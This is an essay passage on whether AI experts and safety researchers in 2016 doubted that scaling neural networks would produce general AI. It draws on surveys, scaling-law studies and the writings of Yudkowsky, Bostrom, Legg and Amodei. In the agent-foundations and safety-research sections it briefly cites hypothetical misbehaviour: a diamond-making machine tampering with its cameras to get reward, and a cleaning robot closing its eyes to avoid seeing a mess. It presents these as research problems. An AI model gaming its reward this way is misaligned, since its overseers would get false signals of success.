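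The sample may well be unrepresentative, because so few of the eligible people took part. Many participants had heard about the survey on Twitter, 58% lived in the United States and 73% worked in universities. But it seems unlikely that as many as half of all eligible researchers agreed with the statement, because about 52% of those who didn't take part would have had to agree, three times the rate among those who did.

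The statement is a greater difficulty. It is extreme in one way, because a single important problem that scaling couldn't solve would make it false. It is also only about language, so someone could accept it and still think that AGI needs something more. Respondents could also disagree with it while thinking that scaling was leading towards AGI. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent work on large models, such as language models, was a significant step towards AGI.

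Michael and colleagues also asked people to predict how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. For the one about scaling, the average prediction was 47%, but the true figure was 17%, the largest error in the survey. Perhaps respondents overestimated support for scaling because its supporters were louder. The 2016 survey found a similar misjudgment. More than half of the machine learning researchers thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher about when HLMI would arrive, although their forecasts were decades apart.

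The NLP researchers were off by 30 percentage points when they estimated what their own colleagues believed that month, which is a reason for caution about the recollections on LessWrong. When Branwen says that practically everyone thought little of neural networks in 2008, he is estimating other people's beliefs from memory, fifteen years later.

The most quoted figure comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an international scientific society for AI. AAAI (2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research and received 475 responses, 67% of them from academics. Of those who answered a question about AGI, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. Fortune (2025) presented this as support for LeCun's view that larger language models won't reach human level. It does support him,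 but the question covered all current approaches, not just language models. The result also doesn't show that 76% had given up on neural networks, since LeCun, who hasn't, would presumably have been in the majority.

AAAI's figures on neural networks are weaker evidence than they seem. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority of AAAI members who answered thought neural networks alone would not be enough for human-level intelligence, and that most wanted heavy use of older methods. "Most" appears to refer to the 61.8% who said human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic techniques. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only slightly over 55% chose reasoning, so the 61.8% amounts to about 160 people, or a third of the whole sample. Of those who chose the topic, 79% said it was relevant to their own research.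 It is also unclear what respondents meant by 50%. A language model that calls a calculator might count as mostly neural if we measure the computing it uses, but half symbolic if we count its parts.

Surveys in 2026 have mostly been about other topics. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and experienced forecasters when AGI would arrive, defining it as outperforming the top 10% of specialists at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person would cost. The median date was 2050, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Neither result shows which methods the respondents expect to work.

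Experts still disagree about scaling. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, a panel convened by Stanford concluded in November 2026 that scaling was running into limits, though this was the judgement of a report and not a poll. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, treats the subject as an open dispute. It separates two questions that people often confuse, whether larger systems will continue to improve and whether the abilities they gain will ever add up to general intelligence. A researcher can be confident about the improvement but doubt that it will lead to general intelligence, which may be why the NLP researchers saw progress towards AGI but rejected the claim that scaling would be enough.

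### What the later answers imply about 2016

In 2022, only 17% of the researchers surveyed thought scaling would solve even the important problems in language, although they had seen GPT-3 and the evidence for scaling was far stronger than in 2016. It is therefore hard to believe that most researchers in 2016 thought scaling would produce general AI, since they would have had to lose confidence in it as the results improved.

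However, university researchers who could not afford to compete may have become less willing to believe that scale was what mattered. By 2022 a handful of companies with enormous computing budgets dominated the work on large models, and 74% of the NLP researchers surveyed thought private firms had too much influence over their field. Over 72% thought the field paid too much attention to scale. In 2016 a graduate student could still train a respectable network on a few graphics chips, and so had less reason to resent the idea that scale mattered.

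The meaning of "current" and "existing" also depends on the date of the survey. If a survey had asked in 2016 whether scaling up existing techniques would be enough, "existing" would have meant the recurrent and image-recognition networks of the time, because the transformer came out a year later. A researcher who was quite sure that deep learning would lead to AGI could have answered no because she expected someone to invent a better network, and the survey would have counted her as a sceptic.

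### How far "most experts doubted it" is true

The evidence is strong that most experts thought general AI was decades away. The surveys from 2006 to 2018 used different definitions and samples, but their typical answers were all decades in the future. A safety researcher who expected a long wait, whatever the method, shared that view with many experts.

Most experts would probably also have doubted that scaling alone would lead to general AI, although no survey before 2019 measured this. The evidence is the later surveys, the popularity of integrative designs at AGI-09, and the third of Müller and Bostrom's respondents who included in their answers methods that nobody knew yet. Each piece of evidence is weak by itself, but all three support this conclusion.

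The surveys don't support the stronger claim that most experts thought neural networks were the wrong approach. Neural networks were among the more popular options in the 2012–2013 poll, before most of their successes, and no option won the support of even half the respondents. The shared-doubt explanation therefore fits safety researchers who thought deep learning would probably need more ideas, which was a mainstream view. It fits less well for those who thought AGI would come from something else entirely, because some experts agreed with them but not a majority.

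### Whether expert opinion was worth following

Agreeing with the experts is a good defence only if the experts were likely to be right. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala, who worked with the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like older predictions that had already failed. The most common forecast was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

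Armstrong and Sotala had also expected this on theoretical grounds. People become good at judgements that they make often and can soon check, as weather forecasters do. Nobody has seen general AI arrive, so nobody has been able to check which clues predict it.

Some evidence does suggest that experts differ from everyone else. In a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise, the experts were clearly more cautious. Two groups of AI and robotics researchers gave median dates of 2065 and 2061 for an even chance of HLMI, while the median among 548 readers of an online article about a poker program was 2039. We can't yet know whether the experts were also more accurate.

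The 2018 survey contains some evidence of poor forecasting by the experts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about four events in the next few years, including the arrival of highly automated cars, and 41 of the 157 experts gave at least one of them a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. Such certainty about the future is nearly always a mistake. The group as a whole also saw a better than 75% chance that the computing used in the largest training runs would keep doubling every three and a half months for another ten years. Probably few of them had calculated that this would mean about 34 doublings, an increase of roughly 20 billion times.

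These failures mostly concern dates and trends. Experts in 2016 knew far better than outsiders what the networks of the time could do, because they trained them and saw the results within hours or days. They had no such practice in judging what a network a thousand times larger would do. A researcher who had watched a network fail at "jump twice" was therefore a good judge of whether that network could combine words, but a much less reliable judge of whether its successors would ever learn to.

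Safety researchers could have known this at the time, since Armstrong and Sotala were their colleagues. If they took Armstrong and Sotala's work seriously, they had little reason to treat a consensus against deep learning as strong evidence or to trust their own forecasts about deep learning.

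## Who expected scaling to work, and the evidence they had

Some people tried to predict what much larger computers and networks could do, and a few of them expected general AI. Safety researchers could have read several of their forecasts before 2019. Others have since said that they expected it too, but even if they remember correctly, their private beliefs can't show what an outsider should have known in 2016.

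### Forecasts from the price of computing

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, came to believe in the 1970s that AI needed far more computing power, while he was trying to make a robot see. Each image from its camera contained about a million points. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalled that the computer at his Stanford laboratory took seconds to go through every point once, and hours to match up the views from two eyes. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, adds that he thought human-level AI needed about a million times more computing power. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. MIRI's faith in theory therefore had a respectable history in mainstream AI.

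Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. In an article republished by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he explains that scientists understand the retina unusually well and that robot vision programs perform similar operations. He calculated that a computer would need about a billion operations a second to detect edges and motion as the retina does, then scaled this up by the number of neurons to get 10 trillion a second for the whole brain. He extended the historical fall in the price of computing to estimate when people could afford that much. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected machines to match human beings within forty years, by 2028.

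Moravec got a good deal wrong. In 1988 he hoped household robots would soon arrive, and ten years later he admitted that there were none. In 1998 he predicted four generations of robots, a decade apart, with the abilities of lizards, mice, monkeys and finally people. Reasoning comes last in this schedule, but computers learned to reason in words before anyone could buy a robot that dependably tidies a kitchen. His estimate of 10 trillion operations a second also covered only the computation needed to run a brain, not to train one. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would take roughly a thousand years at that speed.

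People still argue about what Moravec predicted. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) contains an imaginary conversation in which Moravec forecasts strong AI for about 2010, the year he expected a supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations a second. Several readers objected that Moravec had never said this, and his own writing mostly supports them. The 1998 preface describes the earlier forecast as humanlike performance from a $10,000 computer in forty years. In 2004 Moravec noted that several supercomputers had already passed 10 trillion operations a second, including one that Virginia Tech had assembled from Macintosh computers for about $6 million. If he had expected AI as soon as such a machine existed, he would have had to report a failure, but he remarked that robotics researchers couldn't use these machines and continued to look towards 2030. However, Yudkowsky's reading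 has some basis, because in the 1970s Moravec had suggested that a crash programme could build one enormous humanlike machine in about ten years.

Yudkowsky's main objection doesn't depend on the date. He argued that the arrival of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a builder with that knowledge would need. Moravec could graph only the first of these. This is a fair objection to naming a year, but not to scaling, because it implies that more computing power can make up for knowing less. Yudkowsky was confident that someone who really understood intelligence could build a mind with less computing power than the brain uses, but his argument doesn't rule out that someone who understood very little could build one with more.

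The most precise public forecast came from Shane Legg in December 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as the average of his estimates, with a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He had already been predicting 2025 for a decade.

Legg was relying on better algorithms as well as scale. He thought that computers would soon be fast enough and wrote that "the main question is whether we can find the right algorithms." He was impressed by evidence that the brain learns from rewards in much the way reinforcement learning programs do. He guessed that within ten years researchers would have something that could do the cortex's part well enough, perhaps by developing deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network. He was right about the importance of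 deep networks and reinforcement learning, but, as Branwen complained, DeepMind later abandoned most of the neuroscience that had made him so confident. He also expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020, but that took until 2022.

When Legg's forecast came out, Carl Shulman, who worked for the AI safety organization MIRI for several years, commented under the post that Legg needed a good explanation of why other people with similar knowledge disagreed with him. He mentioned Josh Tenenbaum, an expert on both AI and the brain, who later co-wrote the paper comparing people and machines at Frostbite. Legg replied that hardly anyone followed both AGI and theoretical neuroscience, and that the few he had asked gave roughly similar dates, though he admitted that his sample was probably biased. Shulman's objection is a clear example of shared doubt because he relied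 on the disagreement of other informed people rather than on a theory of intelligence.

What experts published may have understated how many of them took AGI seriously. Legg wrote in the same discussion that most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no presence on the internet and left AGI out of their papers, because they feared other academics would think them cranks.

At the end of 2011 Legg repeated his dates and also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 separate systems had learned each of these abilities, but nobody had combined them in one. DeepMind's Gato came closer in 2022. Legg has hardly changed his forecast since 2011. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he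 gives even odds that by 2028 an AI agent will be able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically do.

### Sutskever, Amodei and OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever argued more directly for larger networks. In *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, he wrote that neural networks had disappointed people in the past because datasets were small and computers were so slow that the networks had to be tiny, and tiny networks can't do much. The post was public by 15 January 2015, when ArnoldIT's *Deep Learning in 4000 Words* recommended it.

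Sutskever also argued from the speed of the brain in MIT Technology Review's *Ilya Sutskever, 29*. People recognise an object in a fraction of a second, but neurons are slow, so the brain has time for only a modest number of steps. A network with a modest number of layers should therefore be able to do the same thing, which is a reason to build large networks. Yudkowsky drew a different conclusion from the slowness of neurons in his 2021 dialogue, though both could be correct. He cited a rule of thumb that the brain completes any quick act of perception in at most 100 successive steps. Since a chip can perform a billion successive steps each second, he concluded that a good enough design would need less computing than the brain, which is a reason to look for a better design.

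Sutskever's argument covers only what people can do almost instantly, and it suggests that suitable weights exist without showing that training will find them. His slides used in *Success is the only possible outcome*, a machine learning lecture (Guerzhoy and Zhang, 2018), were more cautious than the title and described why deep networks cope with new examples as partly an open question. While he was at Google, Sutskever also thought that learning without labelled examples was a mystery, according to O'Reilly's *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*. This was an important gap, because language models later learned in exactly that way.

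By November 2018 he was willing to talk about AGI in front of a large audience. He told the AI Frontiers Conference that OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress and concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility" (Synced, 2018). He did not say how near or how likely, so the forecast cannot be judged right or wrong. In Voices in AI's *Episode 85*, from around the same time, he said that nobody knew when computers would become as smart as people. In the November speech he also urged researchers to prepare for risks such as badly specified goals, which suggests that people could worry about safety and still think highly of neural networks.

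OpenAI had published some of its evidence that May in *AI and Compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They estimated that the amount of computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012. It had grown by a factor of about 300,000 between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games. Doubling every two years would have increased it by a factor of about six over the same period. Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend might well continue for a while and that people should prepare for much more capable systems.

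Growth in training compute soon slowed. GPT-3 came out two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero and, by OpenAI's estimates, took about twice as much computing to train. The earlier trend implied more than 400 times as much. But the slowdown mattered less than developers' decision to spend the money on a more useful task than Go.

Amodei led safety research at OpenAI at the time, and he may have been its firmest believer in scaling. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he had written an internal memo in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It held that clever techniques matter little compared with a few other things. As he remembers them, these were:

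- the amount of computing power
- the amount of data
- the quality and variety of the data
- the length of training
- a goal that remains useful however much you train, such as predicting text or earning rewards
- two technical conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable

The memo's date is uncertain. Amodei says that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. But he also says that Richard Sutton's essay of March 2019 came a couple of years later, which fits 2017 better. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on LessWrong, takes the view that Amodei isn't rewriting history. *AI and Compute* supports this, since it shows that he took computing power very seriously by May 2018. OpenAI kept the memo internal, so MIRI's researchers can't be blamed for ignoring it.

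Amodei was also less certain than the memo's title suggests. He told Patel he thought the odds were about even when he first saw the results of scaling in 2019, which he considered much higher than anyone else's estimate. If someone with OpenAI's unpublished results and a theory that favoured scaling put the odds at 50%, a lower figure was reasonable for someone without either. He admits he would not have predicted such fast progress in programming in particular.

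### How error falls with more data

The best public measurements came from Baidu, the Chinese internet company. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues studied image recognition, speech recognition, translation and text prediction. They trained networks of different sizes on subsets of each training dataset, with each subset about twice the size of the one before. For each subset, they kept the network that made the smallest error on separate test examples. The experiments would have taken a single graphics chip about 50 years.

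On every task, once there was enough data to do better than guessing, the error followed a power law:

error = *a* × (data)^*b*,

where *a* and *b* are constants and *b* is negative. On a graph whose axes both rise in multiples of ten, this is a straight line sloping down, and *b* is its slope. Hestness and colleagues reported that *b* usually lay between −0.07 and −0.35. Most earlier theory had predicted −0.5 or −1, so the networks learned more slowly than theorists expected.

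To halve the error, we need to multiply the data by 2^(−1/*b*). If *b* is −0.35, this factor is 2^2.86, or about 7. If *b* is −0.1, it is 2^10, or about 1,000. The table applies the same formula to the slopes that Hestness and colleagues measured.

| Task | *b* | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising images | −0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Transcribing speech | −0.299 | 10 times as much |
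| Translating German into English | −0.128 | 225 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 1,600 times as much |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 36,000 times as much |

The slope for predicting words falls just outside the range they reported. At the other end, *b* was −0.488, well outside the range, when they counted an image as wrong only if the correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses.

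Hestness and colleagues also found that a better design lowered the whole line without making it steeper. For example, the lines for two quite different word-prediction networks had almost the same slope. The researchers concluded that faster hardware would predictably improve accuracy, whereas finding a better design depended on what they called "unreliable epiphany".

Other researchers had seen power laws before, but usually for one kind of task. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) calls the Baidu results strikingly consistent, but criticizes the lack of an efficient way to find the right network for each amount of data. Hestness and colleagues had found it by trying many networks.

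### Steady progress or a hopeless cost

Two readers could have accepted all of Hestness and colleagues' measurements for language and still drawn opposite conclusions. The researchers trained their word-level networks on at most about 400 million words. Halving the error would have required 36,000 times as many, or about 14 trillion.

The network would have to grow too, roughly in proportion to data^0.7. Training computation is roughly proportional to the amount of data multiplied by the size of the network, so it grows as data^1.7. Training on 36,000 times the data would therefore take about 56 million times the computation, or nearly 26 doublings.

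A reader who trusted the trend in *AI and Compute* would have expected 26 doublings of compute between May 2018 and late 2025, about seven and a half years. A reader who thought budgets would stop growing and chip performance would double every two years would have expected them to take until about 2070, and could reasonably have called scaling hopeless. Hestness and colleagues had run out of memory on their graphics chips, and their longest training runs had taken six weeks. They warned that language models would need much more data to improve significantly.

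Developers did eventually find the money. Amodei told Patel that models now train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so an amount of text that looked absurd in 2017 is now normal. However, both readers assumed that a line measured over a few hundredfold increase in data would continue through another 36,000-fold increase. Hestness and colleagues expected every such line to flatten eventually because some error is impossible to remove, as when guessing the next word of a sentence.

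Even someone sure that the line would continue had no good reason to expect it to lead to general AI. Test error measures how well a network does on new examples from the same source as its training data. Lake and Baroni's SCAN networks had already made almost no errors on one kind of test and failed almost completely on another. Similarly, Amodei recalls that GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction, and that getting better at predicting it did not help much with other kinds of writing. He thinks broad abilities began to appear only when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from all over the internet.

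The average error also doesn't show which mistakes a network has stopped making. Suppose one word in a thousand can be predicted only by following an argument. A network could improve steadily on the other 999 and never learn to reason, or it could learn to reason while its average error hardly changed. Ten times as much data reduced the error in predicting words by about 14%. In 2017 nobody knew whether the next 14% would come from better spelling and grammar or from something closer to understanding.

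### What changed in 2019 and 2020

In February 2019, GPT-2 showed that a network trained only to predict text could also translate and answer questions a little. Amodei remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern, which amounted to a crude version of a statistical method nobody had taught it.

The next month Richard Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that in chess, Go, speech and vision, researchers had repeatedly tried to build in human knowledge and had lost to general methods that used more computing. The essay contained no new measurements and didn't say which general method would win, so Sutton could later call language models a dead end without retracting the essay. But it offered a different outside view from that of Brooks and Chalmers. They had counted failed approaches to AI, which suggested that every approach disappoints,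 whereas Sutton pointed to the times that more computing had beaten built-in human knowledge.

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that the error of transformers followed power laws in network size and computing as well as data, over a far wider range than Hestness and colleagues had covered. The slope for computing was only about −0.05, so halving the error would take about a million times as much computing (2^20), though this was about a fiftieth of the increase that the Baidu slopes implied. Developers could now train small models, extend the line, and estimate how well a large model would perform before paying to train it. Kaplan and colleagues wrongly recommended putting most of any extra computing into larger networks. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed that the amount of data should grow just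 as fast as the network.

GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. It could attempt a new task after reading a few examples, without any change to its weights. This was the evidence missing in 2017 that a predictable fall in error could bring abilities no one had specifically trained. Researchers who still doubted after GPT-3 were rejecting much better evidence than they would have been in 2016.

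### Whether the systems of 2026 count as scaling

Developers reached the systems of 2026 by changing their methods as well as enlarging the networks of 2016. Transformers replaced the recurrent networks that Hestness and colleagues had used for language. After a model has learned to predict text, developers now train it further by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. Models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they can use search engines, calculators and other software.

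Believers in scaling can say that these changes are refinements. Transformers are still neural networks that learn by gradually adjusting their weights, and reinforcement learning is older than AlexNet. Amodei told Patel that reinforcement learning scales just as text prediction did, and that scores on mathematics contests rise by about the same amount each time training is made longer by the same factor. He says he still holds the 2017 hypothesis. The Baidu results also support this view up to a point. If a better design only lowers the line, it achieves a given level of performance sooner, but the old design would eventually have achieved it with more data.

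Sceptics can reply that this argument depends heavily on the word "eventually". On a line as shallow as the one for predicting words, a design that reduced the error by 15% would have the same effect as about 12 times as much data. A few such improvements could make a training run affordable when no company or government would otherwise pay for it. Recurrent networks also can't make full use of thousands of chips working at once. And two networks with equal error might not be equally able, since they can make different mistakes. Patel suggested to Amodei that developers may be scaling the wrong thing, because a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need specially built practice environments to learn how to use a spreadsheet. He thought Sutton might share this objection. Amodei agreed it was puzzling that models need so much more data than people, but guessed that it wouldn't matter.

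Amodei's hypothesis is hard to use to settle the dispute because his list is so broad. It includes a goal that remains useful, which covers reinforcement learning, and the quality of the data, which covers better text. The transformer fits less well, and tools such as calculators aren't on the list. Still, the hypothesis would have been wrong if developers had needed Legg's map of the brain or a reasoning engine written by hand, and so far they have needed neither.

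People who said in 2016 that making the networks of the day larger would not produce general AI may well have been right, and nobody is likely to spend the money to find out. But people who thought that somebody would first have to work out what intelligence is have been much less accurate. The inventors of the transformer were trying to improve machine translation, and the companies that built on their work still can't explain in any detail how the resulting models think.

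## What safety researchers said about neural networks

Yudkowsky was the most prominent of those who thought that somebody would have to work out what intelligence is before anyone could build general AI. He wrote about neural networks for more than twenty years, sometimes about what they could do and sometimes about whether anyone could control them, so it is easy to find quotations that make his doubts seem to be about either subject. His remarks and his colleagues' changed more over time than his critics or defenders usually acknowledge.

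### Yudkowsky's early theory, 2002 to 2008

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Yudkowsky described a mind as a large system of specialised, interdependent parts, organised in five levels from program code up to deliberation. He thought AI researchers suffered from "physics envy" because they kept looking for one simple process that would produce everything else. Anyone who holds this view of the mind will expect little from a single training rule applied to a large, uniform network. Yudkowsky therefore held such a theory before deep learning succeeded, as the framing explanation requires, although he thought it counted against symbolic AI as well.

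Yudkowsky put a similar argument more simply in *Artificial Addition*, a blog post of November 2007. He imagined people who can add but don't know how they do it, and who try to build a calculator by typing in one fact at a time, such as that 34 plus 6 is 40. When this fails, experts suggest a machine that learns sums by reading the web, or a neural network that learns to add without its makers understanding how. He thought the experts were avoiding the question of what addition is. Since an opaque calculator would endanger no one, the story must be about what people can build, and it supports the belief that neural networks would not be enough for general AI.

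Language models have since learned arithmetic from text on the web, one of the ideas he was making fun of. But in 2020 GPT-3 got nearly every two-digit sum right and only about 9% of five-digit ones, so it had not yet learned the general rule for addition.

*The Outside the Box Box*, from the month before, is weaker evidence, because Yudkowsky was complaining about people outside AI who offer neural networks as a daring new idea. In *Logical or Connectionist AI?* (November 2008), he added that the networks' three decades without success didn't justify any particular conclusion. So he declined to make the argument from past failure that his mockery seems to imply. He was much firmer than this when he said that conventional symbolic AI would not yield general intelligence even on "a computer the size of the moon".

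In *Magical Categories*, earlier that year, Yudkowsky had asked why nobody simply trained a network on winning and losing series of chess moves until it could generate winning ones. He answered that people in the 1950s had thought AI might be that easy, and they were wrong. AlphaGo's training later started roughly this way, although DeepMind needed more than that to win. But the chess example was an aside to Yudkowsky's main worry, which was that nobody can teach a machine what "good" means from examples alone, since many rules fit the same examples and the machine may learn the wrong one.

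Eliezer Yudkowsky explained the safety objection most fully in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter drafted in 2006 and published in 2008. He counted neural networks among the most powerful AI techniques, but objected that users couldn't tell how a network reached its decisions and that its inventors had not been thinking about long-term safety. He compared this to the millennium bug, an expensive problem that arose because programmers failed to foresee what later software would need. He most feared that mature, public techniques could be combined into a dangerous AI but could not be used to build a safe one without redoing thirty years of work. He also thought faster computers would make it easier to build AI by brute force, without a deep understanding of thought, but would not help make it safe.

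Yudkowsky wrote this before the mocking blog posts, so MIRI's defenders did not invent the alignability explanation afterwards. That explanation fits awkwardly with *Artificial Addition*, though. He could have held both views if he thought building AI without understanding it was unlikely to work but would be disastrous if it did.

### Tomasik and Bostrom

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to prevent suffering, began following Yudkowsky and Bostrom in 2006. He studied machine learning textbooks to understand AI better, but they made him more doubtful. He recalls in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) that he thought AI programs were "just a bunch of hacks", machine learning was a computer scientist's version of statistics, and neural networks were an elaborate form of logistic regression.

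Logistic regression is a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from measurements *x*₁ and *x*₂:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*)),

where the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the constant *b* come from the data. A single unit in a network can do exactly this calculation, so Tomasik was right about the parts. But one such unit can't learn a rule as simple as "one or the other but not both", while three of them in two layers can.

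He changed his mind because he learned more cognitive science from about 2008, not because of any new result in machine learning. He came to think that the brain's own procedures look as dumb up close as those of existing programs, and the difference between such programs and a mind then seemed to him one of degree. His doubt had come from an idea of what real intelligence should look like, which fits the framing explanation. But he had formed that idea by reading ordinary machine learning textbooks, which is closer to shared doubt.

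Tomasik also admits that for a long time he accepted Yudkowsky's view that an AI might suddenly become superintelligent, because he respected Yudkowsky's opinions and hadn't thought hard about the details. A friend changed his mind in early 2014 by pointing out how much computing power a human-level mind would need. Their disagreement was about the speed of progress rather than neural networks, but it illustrates how one person's view of AI could spread through a small field.

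Bostrom claimed much less in *Superintelligence*. He considered five routes to superintelligence: AI, copying a brain in software, improving human biology, connecting brains to computers, and better networks of people and machines. He thought having several routes made it more likely that one would succeed. He wrote that the abilities to learn and to handle uncertainty would have to be part of an AI's core design, not added later. A deep learning researcher could have agreed with all of this, but Bostrom said little about deep learning, even though the book came out two years after AlexNet.

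In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one rank a year, and that at that rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo, which used deep networks, did so in less than two years. Bostrom had extrapolated from programs that did not use them, and he misjudged the timing by assuming that the method would stay the same.

### Agent foundations

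Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out MIRI's agent foundations agenda in 2014. They were looking for problems that nobody could solve even with unlimited computing power. In 2015, Soares gave the example of a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, that is meant to make as much diamond as possible. A programmer can define diamond exactly, as carbon atoms each bonded to four others, but nobody knows how to write the program. A machine that is rewarded whenever its cameras show diamond may get the most reward by tampering with the cameras.

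Another problem was how to judge mathematical statements without time to prove them. Ordinary probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1. But a sensible person who hasn't calculated the trillion-trillionth digit of π would say there is a 10% chance that it is a 7. In 2016 MIRI's researchers described a procedure called logical induction, whose probabilities for such statements become reasonable in the long run, but it is far too slow to use.

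In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk, Jessica Taylor called the agent foundations problems "agnostic about the details of the system". She said they apply both to machine learning and to other ways of building a good general reasoner. A researcher could have worked on them while expecting deep learning to succeed, so choosing this work is not evidence that someone expected it to fail.

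However, a theory of how a machine should manage its beliefs is most useful to someone who can decide how the machine represents them, or at least find them. People who train a neural network can't easily do either. The agenda didn't officially favor any approach to AI, but it would have been much easier to apply to a system designed to be understood.

### Reactions to AlphaGo

When DeepMind announced in January 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion 5–0, before the match with Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that people often asked him for signs that little time might be left. He said this win was one, unlike Deep Blue's chess victory or robotic cars. He added that he had already named a sudden jump at Go by a neural method as a warning sign, but he had done so in private, so nobody can check the claim.

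He thought the result showed that human intelligence is not all that complicated and that current methods were touching on its foundations. He did not conclude that deep learning in particular would lead to AGI.

AlphaGo affected Yudkowsky's view of the timing a good deal and his view of the method somewhat less. Under the simplest version of the framing explanation, it should barely have affected him. Bensinger later said that Yudkowsky had expected some other approach to master Go first, which fits this reaction.

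Yudkowsky also used DeepMind's results in an old dispute with the economist Robin Hanson. In 2008 Hanson had argued that AI would improve gradually as people accumulated many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, while Yudkowsky expected a few insights to produce sudden leaps. In October 2017 Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo Zero played Go better without using anything people had learned about the game. At least one LessWrong reader had already counted AlphaGo as a point in Yudkowsky's favour. Another objected that the success of deep learning was mostly unrelated to what the two men disagreed about. The objection was fair, because DeepMind succeeded with a general learning method and a great deal of computing power, without a new theory of thought.

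That same month, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky warned against trusting experts' sense that AGI was far away. He thought researchers judged a problem's difficulty by how hard it would be to solve with their current tools. To show that even inventors can badly misjudge their own inventions, he noted that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Any doubts Yudkowsky still had about deep learning in 2017 can't have rested much on those of other experts.

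### Safety research on neural networks, 2016 to 2018

Other safety researchers had started working on the networks themselves. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and three colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They asked how to keep a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase to save time, closing its eyes to avoid seeing a mess, or trying a wet mop on an electric socket. They presented these as practical problems with modern machine learning that people could work on for the sake of ordinary robots, and did not predict that machine learning would lead to AGI.

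A year later Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking a person, about 900 times, which of two short clips looked better. Developers later used the same approach to turn language models into assistants. The researchers couldn't read the network's weights, but they still taught it to do something that was hard to write down as a score. This was evidence against the view that nobody can align opaque systems, but only modest evidence, because anyone can recognise a backflip. The hard cases are those where people can't judge what the system has done.

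MIRI also began a machine learning agenda in 2016. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, listed eight research topics and cited AlphaGo and the Atari work among the reasons for studying them. In her MIRI talk, Taylor assumed that future AI would probably rely heavily on "something like deep learning" and that AGI might well arrive within a couple of decades. She imagined future systems by supposing that current ones would keep getting higher scores. Christiano argued for a similar starting point in an essay that year.

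Taylor wasn't confident in these assumptions. She thought they were plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives, and added that people who expected AGI to look quite different could still find machine learning easier to study. Yudkowsky's name on the agenda doesn't prove that he shared her assumptions, but the agenda does show that MIRI didn't simply ignore deep learning.

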